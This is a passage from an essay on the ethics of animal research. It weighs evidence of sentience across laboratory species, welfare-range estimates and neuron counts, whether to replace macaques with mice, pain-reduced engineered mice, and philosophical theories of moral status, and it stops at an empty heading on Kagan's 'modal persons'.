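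Some critics think the standard is too low because a single experiment can be wrong, as the crab studies showed. Several commentators wanted at least two signs of sentience. Birch replies that policymakers often use doubtful evidence as an excuse to delay decisions for decades. He accepts that a disputed case may need urgent research before the animals are protected, but he thinks they should get the benefit of the doubt if that research finds nothing significant either way.

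Other critics think the standard is too high. The philosopher Rachael Brown argues that several weak lines of evidence can justify precaution when they all point the same way, even if none is statistically significant. The Bayesian calculation supports her, since three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiply the odds by 27. Birch objects that a rule for lawmakers has to be clear, because industries and campaigners will dispute any evidence that is open to interpretation. His argument is reasonable for laws, but it doesn't justify ignoring weak evidence when scientists make decisions in their own laboratories.

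Using whole orders is harder to justify biologically, because an order is a convenient label and its members may not all have the same abilities. Most of the evidence about bees, ants and wasps comes from fairly large species that live in colonies, but most species in the order are solitary, and many are tiny parasitic wasps. Birch concedes that orders are artificial and calls his choice to use them pragmatic. Protecting only the species that researchers have tested would leave out many animals that are probably just as sentient.

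The LSE review relied on a similar argument when it recommended treating all cephalopods as sentient, including the nautilus. It noted that laws for vertebrates already generalise from a few well-studied species, such as rats. But generalising from rats to their close relatives is safer than generalising from octopuses to the nautilus, whose brain differs from an octopus's in ways that might matter.

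The philosopher Colin Klein objects that precaution could also favour experiments on crabs, because the research might help to cure cancer and so reduce human suffering. Birch replies that his rule would bring crabs under welfare law without banning the research. He accepts that if the evidence supports including fruit flies, a great deal of research would come under regulation, but he wants the paperwork to be streamlined.

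### The New York Declaration

In April 2024, scientists and philosophers announced *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) at a New York University conference. It states that there is "strong scientific support" for consciousness in other mammals and birds. It also claims "at least a realistic possibility" of consciousness in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at least cephalopods, decapod crustaceans and insects. It adds that it is irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal. More than 280 researchers signed at first, and the number later rose to about 480.

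The declaration does not specify how likely a "realistic possibility" has to be. A 5% chance and a 50% chance might both qualify, although they could justify very different amounts of protection. The declaration is also about consciousness, so it does not strictly state that any of these animals feel good or bad, which sentience requires. Much of the evidence comes from research on pain, however, and the researchers who reject the declaration as an overstatement presumably doubt that evidence too.

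A philosophical reply, *The Vienna Declaration on The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), calls the signatories' idea of consciousness confused. It traces the idea to Descartes' view that colours and sounds exist in the mind, and says his reasons for it were flawed. The objection may be right about perception, but it does little to explain why an injured rat would drink fentanyl. Someone could reject Descartes entirely and still think the rat is in pain.

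Other critics think the declaration asks too little of scientists. In Kimmela's *A New Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, an animal advocate complains that many of the signatories still promote and carry out research on captive animals. Some critics also ask why animals must wait for more studies of consciousness before people treat them well. It is awkward to inject octopuses with acid to find out whether hurting them is wrong, but without the experiment, people could more easily have gone on assuming that the acid didn't matter.

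### How strong the evidence is for each laboratory species

The evidence of sentience is about equally good for macaques, marmosets, mice and rats. Macaques are more closely related to us than mice are, but this adds almost nothing to the evidence when both have a neocortex and there is so much direct evidence about pain in mammals. Any reason to protect macaques more must be something else, such as a greater capacity to suffer.

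The ratings in this table reflect the quality of the evidence as well as the number of criteria met. Octopuses and adult fruit flies both meet six of the eight criteria, but octopuses get a higher rating because they care for their wounds and, even hours later, avoid the place where they were kept after an injury.

| Animal | Evidence of sentience | Main support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaques and marmosets | Very strong | Brains much like ours, and similar responses to injury | Almost none |
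| Mice and rats | Very strong | Neocortex, and a preference for pain relief when injured | Almost none |
| Adult zebrafish | Strong | Nociceptors, effects of painkillers, and some evidence of choosing them | No neocortex, and few tests of choice |
| Zebrafish larvae | Limited | An opioid reduces the effects of a shock | Developing brain, and mostly tests of immediate reactions |
| Octopuses | Strong | Complex learning, wound care and avoidance of a place linked with pain | Missing control in the main painkiller test |
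| Adult fruit flies | Moderate | Pathways from nociceptors to the brain, learned avoidance and mood-like states | No evidence that they choose painkillers |
| Fruit fly larvae | Limited | Nociceptors, and responses that change with experience | Some of the change happens in the sensory neurons |

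## Whether some animals can suffer more than others

Macaques and mice are both almost certainly sentient. If macaques still deserve more protection, the reason may be that they can suffer more. How much an animal can suffer depends on how intense its bad experiences can be, how long they can last and how many kinds it can have.

### Intensity, duration and variety

*Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species* gives the example that a sprained wrist is usually easier to bear than a broken thigh bone. Its publisher, Rethink Priorities, is a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. It takes the badness of an experience to be its intensity multiplied by its duration, so an hour of pain at intensity six is as bad as two hours at intensity three. Someone who thinks that agony is worse than any amount of mild discomfort would reject the multiplication, but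 it is the simplest way to put a short operation and a long confinement on the same scale.

If a mouse's experience runs faster than a macaque's, the mouse goes through more in the same minute, so clock time may be the wrong measure of how long an animal suffers. Jason Schukraft, who studied this for Rethink Priorities, estimated about a 70% chance that animals differ in this way enough to matter morally. One possible sign is how fast a light can flicker before an animal sees it as steady, but he thought there was only about a 40% chance that this roughly tracks the speed of experience, even under ideal conditions.

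Besides pain, fear and boredom, a monkey may feel something like grief when it loses a companion, and dread if it recognises the corridor to the operating room. Valadez, in *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, argues that apes can relive particular events from their past, and so can suffer lasting trauma of a kind that frogs and crickets probably cannot. He concludes that sentient animals have different levels of moral status. But someone who gives equal suffering equal weight can accept his claims about trauma without accepting those levels, because an ape with lifelong trauma suffers more.

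The capacity for more kinds of suffering also matters only when an experiment causes those kinds. If macaques grieve and mice do not, that is a reason to worry more about separating macaques from their companions, but not about giving them a ten-second injection without removing them from their group.

### Welfare range

A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states an animal can be in at a given moment. Suppose a human's states run from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5, so the chicken's range is 10% of the human's. If each is halfway between neutral (0) and its worst state, the human is at −25 and the chicken at −2.5, so the human is suffering ten times as much.

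The range describes what an animal *could* feel. A slightly bored macaque with a very wide range suffers less than a mouse in agony. If equal suffering counts equally, a wide range doesn't give the macaque higher moral status, and the range matters because it helps predict how much a given procedure will hurt. Like genetic similarity, it is a proxy, in this case for the harm an experiment does.

### Do simpler minds suffer less?

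People often assume that some animals can suffer more than others. A patient with stomach cancer feels pain and also knows that the disease may kill her, while a rat with the same tumour has only the pain. Prescott (2010), in *Ethics of primate use*, says that the ability to anticipate pain, reflect on it and remember it could add to a primate's suffering. He finds the evidence for this kind of self-awareness strongest in the great apes.

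Anticipation could make a large difference to how much an animal suffers. Suppose a procedure causes an hour of pain at intensity six in both a macaque and a mouse, and the macaque also spends the five hours beforehand in dread at intensity two. Multiplying intensity by hours gives a total of 6 for the mouse and 16 for the macaque.

In *The Realm of Rights*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) thought it worse, other things being equal, to cause pain to an animal than to an adult human. The adult can think past the pain to what comes afterwards, but "there is nothing for the animal but the pain itself". She said the same of human babies.

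Akhtar (2012) develops this point at greater length in *Animal Pain and Welfare*. People can often make pain less intense by remembering that it passed last time, expecting it to pass again or attending to something else. They also accept pain now for benefits later, as when a patient agrees to an operation so that she can walk again. An animal that cannot think about its future can do neither. The operation may hurt the patient just as much at the time, but the later benefit makes the pain less bad for her life as a whole.

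Both arguments assume that animals have little sense of past or future, but there is good evidence that this is exaggerated. *Animals Suffer Too* (Rakover, 2019) describes an experiment that Rakover published in 1975. He gave rats electric shocks in a box, paired with a light, so that they came to fear the light. He then moved each rat to a second box and opened a hatch between the two. He switched on the light in the first box and passed a slowly increasing current through the floor of the second. The first box was now harmless, but the rats did not know that. On average, they stayed in the second box until the current reached about 23% of the original shock (about 0.46 milliamps for a rat trained with 2 milliamps), then went back to the first.

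The rats' fear was bad enough that they accepted some pain to avoid what frightened them. The 23% does not mean that fear was 23% as bad as the shock, since pain may not increase in proportion to the current, and a frightened rat may also have frozen. The experiment also does not show whether rats suffer more or less than people, and Rakover admits that he cannot measure this. But it is evidence against the idea that a rat's suffering consists only of what it senses at that moment.

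In *Ethical and Animal Welfare Considerations in Relation to Species Selection*, the veterinary scientist John Webster (2014) thinks the capacity to suffer depends on an animal's emotions and not necessarily on its intelligence. Animals try to cope with what happens to them, and when they keep failing they can become chronically anxious or stop trying. Suffering in this way takes very little reasoning. Understanding can ease suffering, as it does for someone facing dental surgery, or worsen it, as it does for someone with stomach cancer. Webster therefore sees no basis for assuming that a rat or a pig suffers less than a monkey.

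Understanding probably eases some pains and worsens others, so there may be no single answer to whether some animals can suffer more than others. Scientists choosing between laboratory species face a narrower question, because they cannot explain the experiment to a mouse or a macaque. A macaque may remember the restraint chair well enough to dread it, but not understand enough to take comfort in knowing that the session will end. If so, intelligence might increase suffering up to a point and relieve it only beyond that, and macaques could be worse off than both mice and people, though nobody has tested this. A macaque can still learn from experience that the sessions end and that juice follows, which is one reason to train it patiently with rewards.

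### What isolation and restraint do

The best evidence that monkeys suffer in ways relevant to laboratory life probably comes from isolation experiments. Harry Harlow and other psychologists separated young monkeys from their mothers and companions, and the monkeys fell into states that looked like depression. Prescott takes monkeys' intense social lives as a sign that they may suffer more from confinement and relative isolation than other common laboratory animals do. He also quotes the Boyd Group, a forum on animal research, which found "strong, though not incontestable, evidence" that research can cause monkeys more social and mental suffering than it causes other laboratory species.

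Rodents are social too. Balwit's *Raising Welfare for Lab Rodents* lists changes that make rats and mice less anxious or less sensitive to pain, including company, room to forage and being picked up in a tunnel. The animals also play and explore more. In a 2016 study, rats that experimenters tickled made happy-sounding calls and jumped about, and tickling suppressed their anxious behaviour. A rat kept alone in a bare cage goes without all of this. According to Balwit, laboratories usually kill rodents by slowly filling the cage with carbon dioxide, which makes them anxious before it makes them unconscious, so even a death without surgery or injury can involve fear.

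*Comfortable Quarters for Laboratory Animals*, from the Animal Welfare Institute, quotes Canadian guidance that any restrained animal undergoes physiological and hormonal changes. A rise in stress hormones can show that a mouse and a macaque both dislike restraint, but not which of them feels worse, because the same amount of hormone might accompany quite different feelings in different brains.

More research of the usual kind would not solve this problem. AWI's *Refinements for Rodents and Rabbits in Research Laboratories* (2026) draws on 202 articles about mice and 127 about rats, but finding that mice housed alone do worse than mice housed in groups does not show how a mouse housed alone feels compared with a macaque housed alone. Browning, in *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons*, says that welfare science has methods for measuring how an individual is doing but no established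 method for comparing individuals, especially across species. In her journal article on the same problem, Browning imagines a zoo manager who can afford either new logs for ten lungfish or a heated rock for a lion. The manager can find out that the lungfish would enjoy the logs and the lion would enjoy the rock, and still not know which purchase would do more good.

People are also better at recognising suffering in some animals than in others. Webster describes sheep as stoic and stone-faced, so recognising their pain takes knowledge of very subtle signals. Prescott mentions the worry that people find it hard to empathise with species unlike themselves, and that the special status of monkeys may partly reflect this. The evidence from isolation is still a fairly good reason to keep monkeys in company, but it is weak evidence that a monkey's worst experiences are *more intense* than a mouse's.

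### Counting neurons

A simple way to estimate differences in animals' capacity to suffer is to count their neurons. A macaque has about 6.4 billion. This method, which people who compare animal charities sometimes call *moral weight* by neuron count, assumes that an animal with twice as many neurons can suffer twice as intensely.

Estimates of the number of neurons in a mouse's brain vary with the type of mouse. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* reports 50.5 million neurons in C57BL/6 ("black-6") mice, a common laboratory strain. Earlier work with the same counting method found about 70 million in Swiss mice. A macaque therefore has about 127 times as many neurons as a black-6 mouse and about 91 times as many as a Swiss mouse.

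Treating neurons as comparable units makes some biological sense. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* compares rodents with primates, including macaques and humans, and concludes that each neuron uses roughly the same amount of energy in all of them. But similar energy use does not show that each neuron contributes equally to suffering.

*Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (Brobin, 2026) summarises the philosopher Adam Shriver's case against using neuron counts in this way. Many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling. The cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, holds more than half of the neurons in most mammals' brains. Neurons also differ in size, how fast they fire and how many connections they have, so two animals with equal counts could have very different welfare ranges.

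The implications are also hard to accept. A human has roughly 86 billion neurons, so if the capacity to suffer were proportional to neuron count, a macaque's worst pain would be about 7% as bad as a human's, and a mouse's less than 0.1% as bad. An octopus, with 500 million neurons, could suffer at least seven times as much as a mouse. Nobody supposes that people with unusually large brains feel more pain when they break a leg. More neurons may well allow more kinds of experience, or finer distinctions between them, without making the worst experiences more intense.

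### Rethink Priorities' estimates

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* uses a wider set of clues. It covers 11 farmed species, from pigs to silkworms, and sets the human welfare range at 1. The researchers assumed that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally.

Since nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's feelings directly, the researchers started from theories of what feelings are for. Feelings might mark things as good or bad, provide a common currency for choosing between options, or help an animal learn. The researchers searched the scientific literature for more than 100 traits that could go with these functions, such as the ability to stop a response that used to bring a reward and switch to another. They fed the results into several models and used simulations to combine the models' outputs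 into a range of possible values for each species. They also adjusted for the speed of experience and the probability that the animal is sentient.

The philosopher Bob Fischer, who led the project, later edited *Weighing Animal Welfare*, a book with revised figures. It uses the same basic method, but some of the numbers are very different.

| Species | First estimate (median) | 5th to 95th percentile | Book estimate (mean) |
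|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004–1.471 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0–0.568 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0–1.149 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0–0.196 | 0.073 |

The estimate for shrimp rose almost ninefold and now equals the one for octopuses. Fischer has said that Rethink Priorities endorses the book's figures and no longer endorses the earlier ones.

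The intervals are very wide. The pig's runs from almost nothing to slightly above the human value. The top end comes from a model based on an idea much like Akhtar's, that animals feel things more strongly because they cannot reason their feelings away. A rival model is based on the assumption that more intelligent animals can experience more, but it still gives pigs between 0.23 and 0.49. Switching from the first model to the second therefore changes the pig's figure by a factor of two to five, which is small compared with the gap in neuron counts.

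Rethink Priorities trusts its rough comparisons more than its exact figures. If the animals are sentient and only experiences matter, the researchers give a 65% chance that the vertebrates they studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of humans'. They give a 70% chance that none of those animals has a range more than double another's. In *New Open Access Book*, Bob Fischer still maintains that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than human pain.

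Brobin's criticisms, from June 2026, mostly concern the model that he says contributes most to the results. The more traits an animal has, the wider the range the model gives it, so a species that few people have studied will seem to lack traits and to suffer less. The model also records each trait as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both count as "social" although bonobos' social lives are far more complicated. Some of the traits may not belong on the list. Anxiety, for example, might widen an animal's range, but it might also crowd out other feelings and leave the worst moments no more intense. If the traits' effects multiply instead of adding up, all the numbers change.

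In a reply, Fischer agreed with all of this and called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He pointed out that better data would probably raise the estimates for fish and flies, while a scale that allowed for degrees would lower some of them. He wrote that the numbers make sense only to someone who already expects small differences between species and thinks that anyone who claims a large one has to justify it.

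That assumption matters more than any of the traits. It is a reasonable guard against human prejudice, but it favours using a few large animals over many small ones when a scientist has to choose between them. Someone who began by assuming that animals with small brains feel little would need a lot of evidence to change their mind, and the evidence about traits is too weak to settle the question.

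People still disagree about the starting point. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations between causes that help humans and animals, and a quiz for donors who want to apply their own values. One commenter, Vasco Grilo, complained that the lowest option above zero gave shrimp 0.1% of a human's welfare range. He thought it reasonable to use neuron counts instead, which would give shrimp about a millionth. Another worry is that small differences in welfare range make tiny creatures count for too much. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* argues that the project's assumptions, extended to microbes, would make them matter more than all animals put together. It suggests that Fischer thinks the method does not apply to organisms that simple.

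Another option is to put off comparing species for as long as possible. Welfare Footprint's *Frequently asked questions* describes a method that estimates how long animals spend in pain of different intensities, with any adjustment between species as an optional last step. This works well for comparing two ways of keeping mice, but a laboratory choosing between mice and macaques still has to make that adjustment.

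### Replacing two macaques with 200 mice

Suppose a laboratory could answer the same question with either 2 macaques or 200 mice. The total suffering in each case is roughly:

```
animals × time × severity × welfare range
```

Severity here means how far the procedure pushes an animal towards the worst state it can be in. If the procedure lasts equally long and is equally severe for both species, using 100 mice instead of one macaque reduces total suffering only if a macaque's welfare range is more than 100 times a mouse's.

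Rethink Priorities has not published a welfare range for mice or macaques. Balwit suggests using the pig's figure for rodents, because mice fall between pigs and primates in genetic similarity to humans. This argument is weak, since the order depends on how one measures similarity, and genes are a poor guide to intensity of feeling. But as an illustration, if the mouse is given the pig's first estimate, 0.515, and the macaque the human value of 1, the macaque's range is 1.9 times the mouse's. The value of 1 is probably too high for the macaque.

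Grilo found that the book's estimates roughly fit a curve in which an animal's range is its number of neurons raised to the power 0.188. On that curve, an animal with 91 times as many neurons as another has a range only 2.3 times as large.

| Way of comparing | Macaque's range as a multiple of a mouse's | Suffering of 200 mice compared with 2 macaques |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 1 | 100 times |
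| Pig's estimate for the mouse, human value for the macaque | 1.9 | about 50 times |
| Grilo's curve, Swiss mouse | 2.3 | about 43 times |
| Neuron count, Swiss mouse | 91 | 1.1 times |
| Neuron count, black-6 mouse | 127 | 0.8 times |

Only the last row favours the mice. Even there, the result depends on the strain, and it is hard to believe that replacing the laboratory's macaques with black-6 mice would be right but replacing them with Swiss mice would be wrong. Black-6 mice are inbred and prone to heart disease and hearing loss, according to Balwit, so they may well have worse lives than Swiss mice.

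The published estimates count against using the mice, even under assumptions that favour using them. Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting the view that only experiences matter might lower its figures by about two thirds, which would raise the ratio from 1.9 to about 6. If a mouse were assigned the first estimate for a black soldier fly, 0.013, the ratio would be 77, still short of 100. The laboratory can prefer the mice only if it thinks that intensity rises almost in proportion to the number of neurons, or faster.

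Adding the probability of sentience changes little. The published welfare ranges already include it, so only the neuron counts need adjusting. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical document from the same project, gives pigs an average probability of 0.925. If mice have the same probability and macaques have 0.99, the ratio needed to justify the swap falls from 100 to about 93. The Swiss mouse's ratio of 91 is still too low. The adjustment matters more for animals whose sentience is in doubt. The document gives fruit flies a probability of 0.451, so the ratio needed for 200 flies would be about 46. A fly has so few neurons that the swap would easily meet that threshold on a neuron count.

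The assumption that every animal spends equal time in the experiment matters much more. Laboratories may use a macaque for years and a mouse for weeks. If the 2 macaques each spent five years in the experiment and the 200 mice each spent one month, the totals would be 10 macaque-years and about 17 mouse-years, and the ratio needed to justify the swap would fall to 1.7. Both of the published comparisons, at 1.9 and 2.3, would then narrowly favour using the mice. If each mouse spent three months instead, the ratio needed would be 5, and both would favour using the macaques again. A laboratory can find out how long its animals will spend in an experiment far more easily than how intensely they feel.

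Severity may also differ. A month alone might push a macaque further towards its worst state than it would a mouse, or the other way round, depending on how each normally lives. In Webster's example, a dog may be easier to handle than a pig during a procedure, but more anxious before it or when away from its carer. He thinks scientists should add up all the harms in each case, and denies that swapping one mammal for another counts as replacement under the Three Rs. If killing an animal painlessly harms it, the 200 deaths also count against using the mice.

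### Mice engineered to feel less pain

Scientists could also reduce suffering by changing the animals' genes. Balwit describes how the laboratory of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried switching off *SCN9A*, a gene mice need to feel most kinds of pain. The mice could then no longer protect themselves properly from their surroundings or from one another. Esvelt has since looked at another gene, *FAAH*. Mice without it seem to feel less pain but still enough to avoid injury, and they may be less anxious too, although studies disagree about how much.

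Shriver argued in 2009 for replacing farm animals with animals engineered to mind pain less. Katrien Devolder and Matthias Eggel later defended a similar proposal for most research animals. Pain research would have to be an exception, since a mouse that hardly minds pain can't be used to test whether a new painkiller makes it mind pain less. Neuroscientists might also worry that the altered gene would affect whatever else they were studying.

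For a utilitarian, the case for using mice engineered to suffer less is strong if the experiment will go ahead anyway. In the hypothetical experiment that caused 50 mice a total of 500 units of suffering for an expected benefit of 300, engineered mice that suffered half as much would reduce the harm to 250 units, and the experiment could be justified. But if easier approval led the laboratory to use 100 mice, the harm would return to 500 units. Some people in animal welfare also worry that making animals less sensitive does nothing to stop their exploitation. Engineered mice would still need company and decent cages, because a mouse that feels less pain can presumably still be lonely or bored.

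These mice also show what is wrong with ranking animals directly by welfare range. Suppose an ordinary mouse's states run from −10 to 10, and engineering raises the worst state to −5. The mouse's range shrinks from 20 to 15 only because its worst pains are milder. It would be perverse to say that the mouse matters less, or that pain at −4 counts for less in this mouse than in an ordinary one. Scientists have less reason to worry about a particular operation on the engineered mouse only because the operation would hurt it less.

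Regan would say that less suffering would not make it acceptable to use the mice, because a mouse that feels little pain is still a subject of a life. The strongest support for his view may come from a human case. Balwit mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no pain or psychological suffering, probably because of a mutation connected with *FAAH*. Nobody thinks her condition would entitle a scientist to implant electrodes in her brain without asking her. Someone who would allow the same operation on an engineered mouse therefore needs to identify a difference between them other than how much it would hurt. The obvious candidate is that Cameron can understand what the scientist wants and refuse.

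## Whether greater cognitive complexity earns greater protection

Many people think that the ability to understand and refuse an experiment should affect how a being is treated, even when the suffering is equal. They also tend to think that macaques differ from mice in the same way, though to a smaller degree.

Cognitive complexity could matter in three ways. It could change how much an animal suffers, although understanding seems to make some pains worse and others easier to bear. It could give an animal more to lose by dying. It could also raise moral status directly, so that a macaque's interests would count for more than a mouse's even when both had the same amount at stake.

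### What a mouse and a macaque lose by dying

The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2015) argues in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death* that how bad a painless death is for an animal depends mainly on how much good life it would otherwise have had, and on how strongly its mind at death is connected to the mind it would have had when those good things happened.

In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan counts memories, lasting beliefs and desires fulfilled years later as links between an individual's present and future life. A medical student has many such links to her life at forty, while a newborn has hardly any. If only the amount of lost life mattered, the worst time to die would be immediately after we begin to exist, which McMahan finds very hard to believe. He thinks most animals resemble the newborn throughout their lives because they live mostly in the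 present.

Suppose a technician painlessly kills a young mouse with 2 good years ahead of it and a young macaque with 20. In this example, each year of life has a value of 1 for the mouse and 2 for the macaque, because the macaque can enjoy more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mouse's average connection to its future is 0.1 and the macaque's is 0.3. The lifespans are realistic, but the other numbers are invented.

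```
loss = years × value per year × connection

Mouse:    2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2
Macaque: 20 × 2 × 0.3 = 12
```

The macaque loses 60 times as much as the mouse, mostly because it lives longer, and lifespan is not a cognitive ability. The richer life and the stronger connection together multiply the loss by only six.

Even at a ratio of 60, the loss from death alone would not justify replacing 2 macaques with 200 mice, because the mice would lose 40 units in total and the macaques 24. The result also depends on how the animals would otherwise have lived. A macaque that would have spent its remaining years alone in a cage loses much less than one that could have retired to a sanctuary, but a laboratory can hardly use its own bad housing to excuse the killing.

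McMahan's theory has some awkward results. In one of his examples, an animal will soon die painlessly unless someone saves it. If it lives, it will have a few happy days, then five years that are neither good nor bad, and then a few weeks of intense suffering before it dies. The theory can imply that we should save it, because the suffering is so far off that the animal's present interest in avoiding it is weak. McMahan admits that this seems quite counterintuitive.

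The philosopher Elizabeth Harman objects using the example of a sick horse. Surgery now would cause the horse two weeks of suffering but give it fifteen healthy years. Without surgery, it would live comfortably for five years, suffer horribly for several months and die. Harman thinks McMahan's theory wrongly favours leaving the horse untreated. McMahan replies that the horse will be alive in five years either way, and its interest in avoiding the pain will be strong by then, so we should count that future interest too. This seems right, and it means a scientist can't discount the pain an implant will cause a monkey three years from now.

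### Persons and the limits on using them

Some killings are seriously wrong even though the victim loses almost nothing. McMahan gives the example of a man who will die tomorrow and can only lie in bed until then. Killing him today would still be wrong, and McMahan thinks this is because it would fail to respect him as an autonomous person.

John Locke defined a *person* as a thinking, intelligent being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times. In this sense, a person is not the same as a human being. More recent philosophers often treat personhood as a cluster of abilities, including reasoning, language, self-awareness, moral agency and acting on intentions. A being can be a person without fully having all of these abilities.

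Palacios-González (2015), in *The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs*, explains that McMahan's full theory has two tiers. Above a threshold, all persons deserve the same respect, and killing any of them is equally wrong, other things being equal. Below it, the wrongness of killing depends on the animal's time-relative interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, being above such a threshold is usually taken to mean that nobody may kill one person to save several others, or experiment on her against her will, though some philosophers allow exceptions when a very large number of lives are at stake.

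Great apes are probably close to the threshold of personhood. They make tools, shift their alliances and use mirrors to inspect parts of their bodies that they can't otherwise see. They are less able than normal adult humans to use language and reflect on their own conduct, so Palacios-González calls them *borderline persons*. Following the philosopher David DeGrazia, he thinks we should protect them fully, much as we protect children who cannot yet run their own lives.

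A threshold for personhood helps a macaque much less. If neither macaques nor mice reach it, both are in the lower tier, and the macaque gets more protection than the mouse only to the extent that it has more to lose. The threshold is also hard to defend. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* discusses the worry that a being just short of the required ability misses out on a whole tier of protection, although it hardly differs from one that just qualifies.

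### Kagan's degrees of status

Shelly Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, defends several levels of moral status instead of two. The features that make a being count morally, such as feeling and the ability to pursue goals, come in degrees, and he thinks beings with more of them should normally count for more. To use invented figures, if a macaque had a status of 0.6 and a mouse 0.3, ten units of pain would count as six in the macaque and three in the mouse, even though the pain felt equally bad to both. Kagan does not claim to know the real figures.

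One of Kagan's main arguments in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* is about fairness. Many people think we should give some priority to helping whoever is worse off. Even a contented mouse has a much poorer life than a rather unhappy person, so if the two had equal status, we should often help the mouse first. Kagan finds this implausible and concludes that the mouse has a weaker claim. The argument is a problem for people who believe in both equal status and priority for the worse off, but not for utilitarians who simply add up welfare.

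If status rises with ability, clever people should matter more than less clever people. Kagan tries to avoid this by saying that moral rules must suit the limited creatures who follow them. We could not keep track of hundreds of levels, so he expects about half a dozen, with all ordinary adults on the same one. He offers these animal levels tentatively, since he says he knows too little about what different animals can do:

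| Level | Kagan's examples |
|---|---|
| Closest to persons | Great apes, dolphins, whales, squid |
| Highly intelligent | Dogs, pigs, parrots |
| Middle | Rabbits, cows, squirrels |
| Lower | Fish, reptiles, most birds |
| Lowest | Insects, spiders |

In practice, we would usually assign an animal to a level by its species, as a proxy for mental ability, but exceptional individuals could move up or down. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that takes a supervitamin and starts writing poetry. It would still be a dog, but we should give it the status of a person.

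Kagan's method is a sensible way to write rules, but it is less convincing as an account of what animals are owed for their own sakes. If people had better memories, the method might produce more levels, and some animals' status would change even though the animals themselves had not. Kagan also accepts that the method could in principle produce only one level, giving every being that counts at all the same status.

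Kagan does not think any of this excuses current practice. He calls our treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

### The case for equal consideration

In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Joseph Millum ask why greater intelligence should make the same pain matter more. Sentience is plainly relevant to whether pain matters, because without it there is no pain, and the harm of death is plainly relevant to whether killing is wrong. But if a person and a cat suffer equally, the person's ability to do algebra does not seem to give anyone a stronger reason to stop her pain than the cat's.

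They also think views that assign unequal moral status are unstable. If persons rank above animals because of their abilities, then dogs should rank above mice for the same reason, and some persons above others. Kagan's limited number of levels of status is an answer to this, though it depends on the limitations of the people applying the rules.

Most people feel that humans matter more, but DeGrazia and Millum give this intuition little weight. The people making the judgment benefit from it, people have often been biased against those who seem different from them, and the animals can't object. Kagan could reply that his opponents also rely on intuitions, such as the intuition that equal pains are equally bad. But nobody gets new medicines or cheaper food by believing that a mouse's pain counts fully, so there is less reason to suspect that this belief is self-serving.

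For DeGrazia and Millum, cognition helps determine who has rights. They imagine Abe, a new father and former champion rower, whose country forces him to leave his family and train for the Olympics. Abe understands his life as a continuing story, and the order wrecks a plan central to it. An animal that lives from moment to moment has no long-term projects like this. DeGrazia and Millum argue that persons need rights to protect such projects from being sacrificed for the general good.

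On DeGrazia and Millum's view, animals with some awareness of themselves over time would also have rights, but weaker ones that a large enough benefit could override. Equal pains in a macaque and a mouse would count equally, but a macaque that remembers its past and anticipates its future might have a right that the mouse lacks. This reasoning is better than an appeal to intelligence alone, because it identifies something that the right protects.

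### The argument from marginal cases

All these theories face a problem about human beings who have less complex minds than some animals. Philosophers call it the argument from marginal cases, an unfortunate name for an argument about people:

1. If cognitive complexity determines how much protection a being deserves, then two beings with equally complex minds deserve equal protection.
2. Some humans have minds no more complex than a macaque's.
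3. So those humans deserve no more protection than a macaque.

Infants are one example. Another is an adult whom DeGrazia and Millum call Fred, whose severe cognitive disability permanently prevents him from becoming a person in Locke's sense. Hardly anyone would allow a scientist to implant electrodes in Fred's brain for the benefit of others. Someone who would allow it in a macaque must therefore justify the difference by something other than Fred's cognitive abilities.

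The most common answer is that Fred belongs to a species whose members are normally persons. Carl Cohen defended a view like this, and James Rachels's example of a chimpanzee that applies to university is an objection to it. Courts have also relied on it. In 2013, the Nonhuman Rights Project asked a New York court to free Tommy, a chimpanzee living in a cage, through habeas corpus, a legal procedure that requires a captor to justify holding someone. *Simian Selves* (Shmuely, 2026) recounts that the group submitted statements from nine experts on ape minds. The courts did not dispute the science but refused because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. In 2017, an appeal court acknowledged that infants and comatose people can't bear duties either, but said that they are "still human beings, members of the human community". That answer doesn't explain why a baby's membership of that community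 should matter more than what it shares with Tommy.

Appealing to potential is a better answer for infants, since most of them will become persons, but it does not justify protecting Fred, who will not. It also gives embryos a high status, which many people reject. In general, the potential to have something later does not give a being the claims that come with having it now.

If Fred's protection came from his relationships with the family and neighbours who love him, a man like him whom everyone had abandoned would lose it when he seems to need it most. Palacios-González imagines an institution that raises abandoned people for their organs, with carers who work remotely so that nobody becomes attached to them. The relationship view implies that this would not be wrong, which is a good reason to reject it. The view would also give a macaque with a devoted keeper the same standing as Fred.

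We have practical reasons to treat every human as a person. Officials who had to decide which humans qualified would make terrible mistakes, and any of us could become cognitively impaired. These reasons may well be the best argument for a legal rule that protects all humans equally. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such reasons protect someone like Fred for the sake of other people. They don't explain why experimenting on him would wrong *him*.

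### Kagan's "modal persons"

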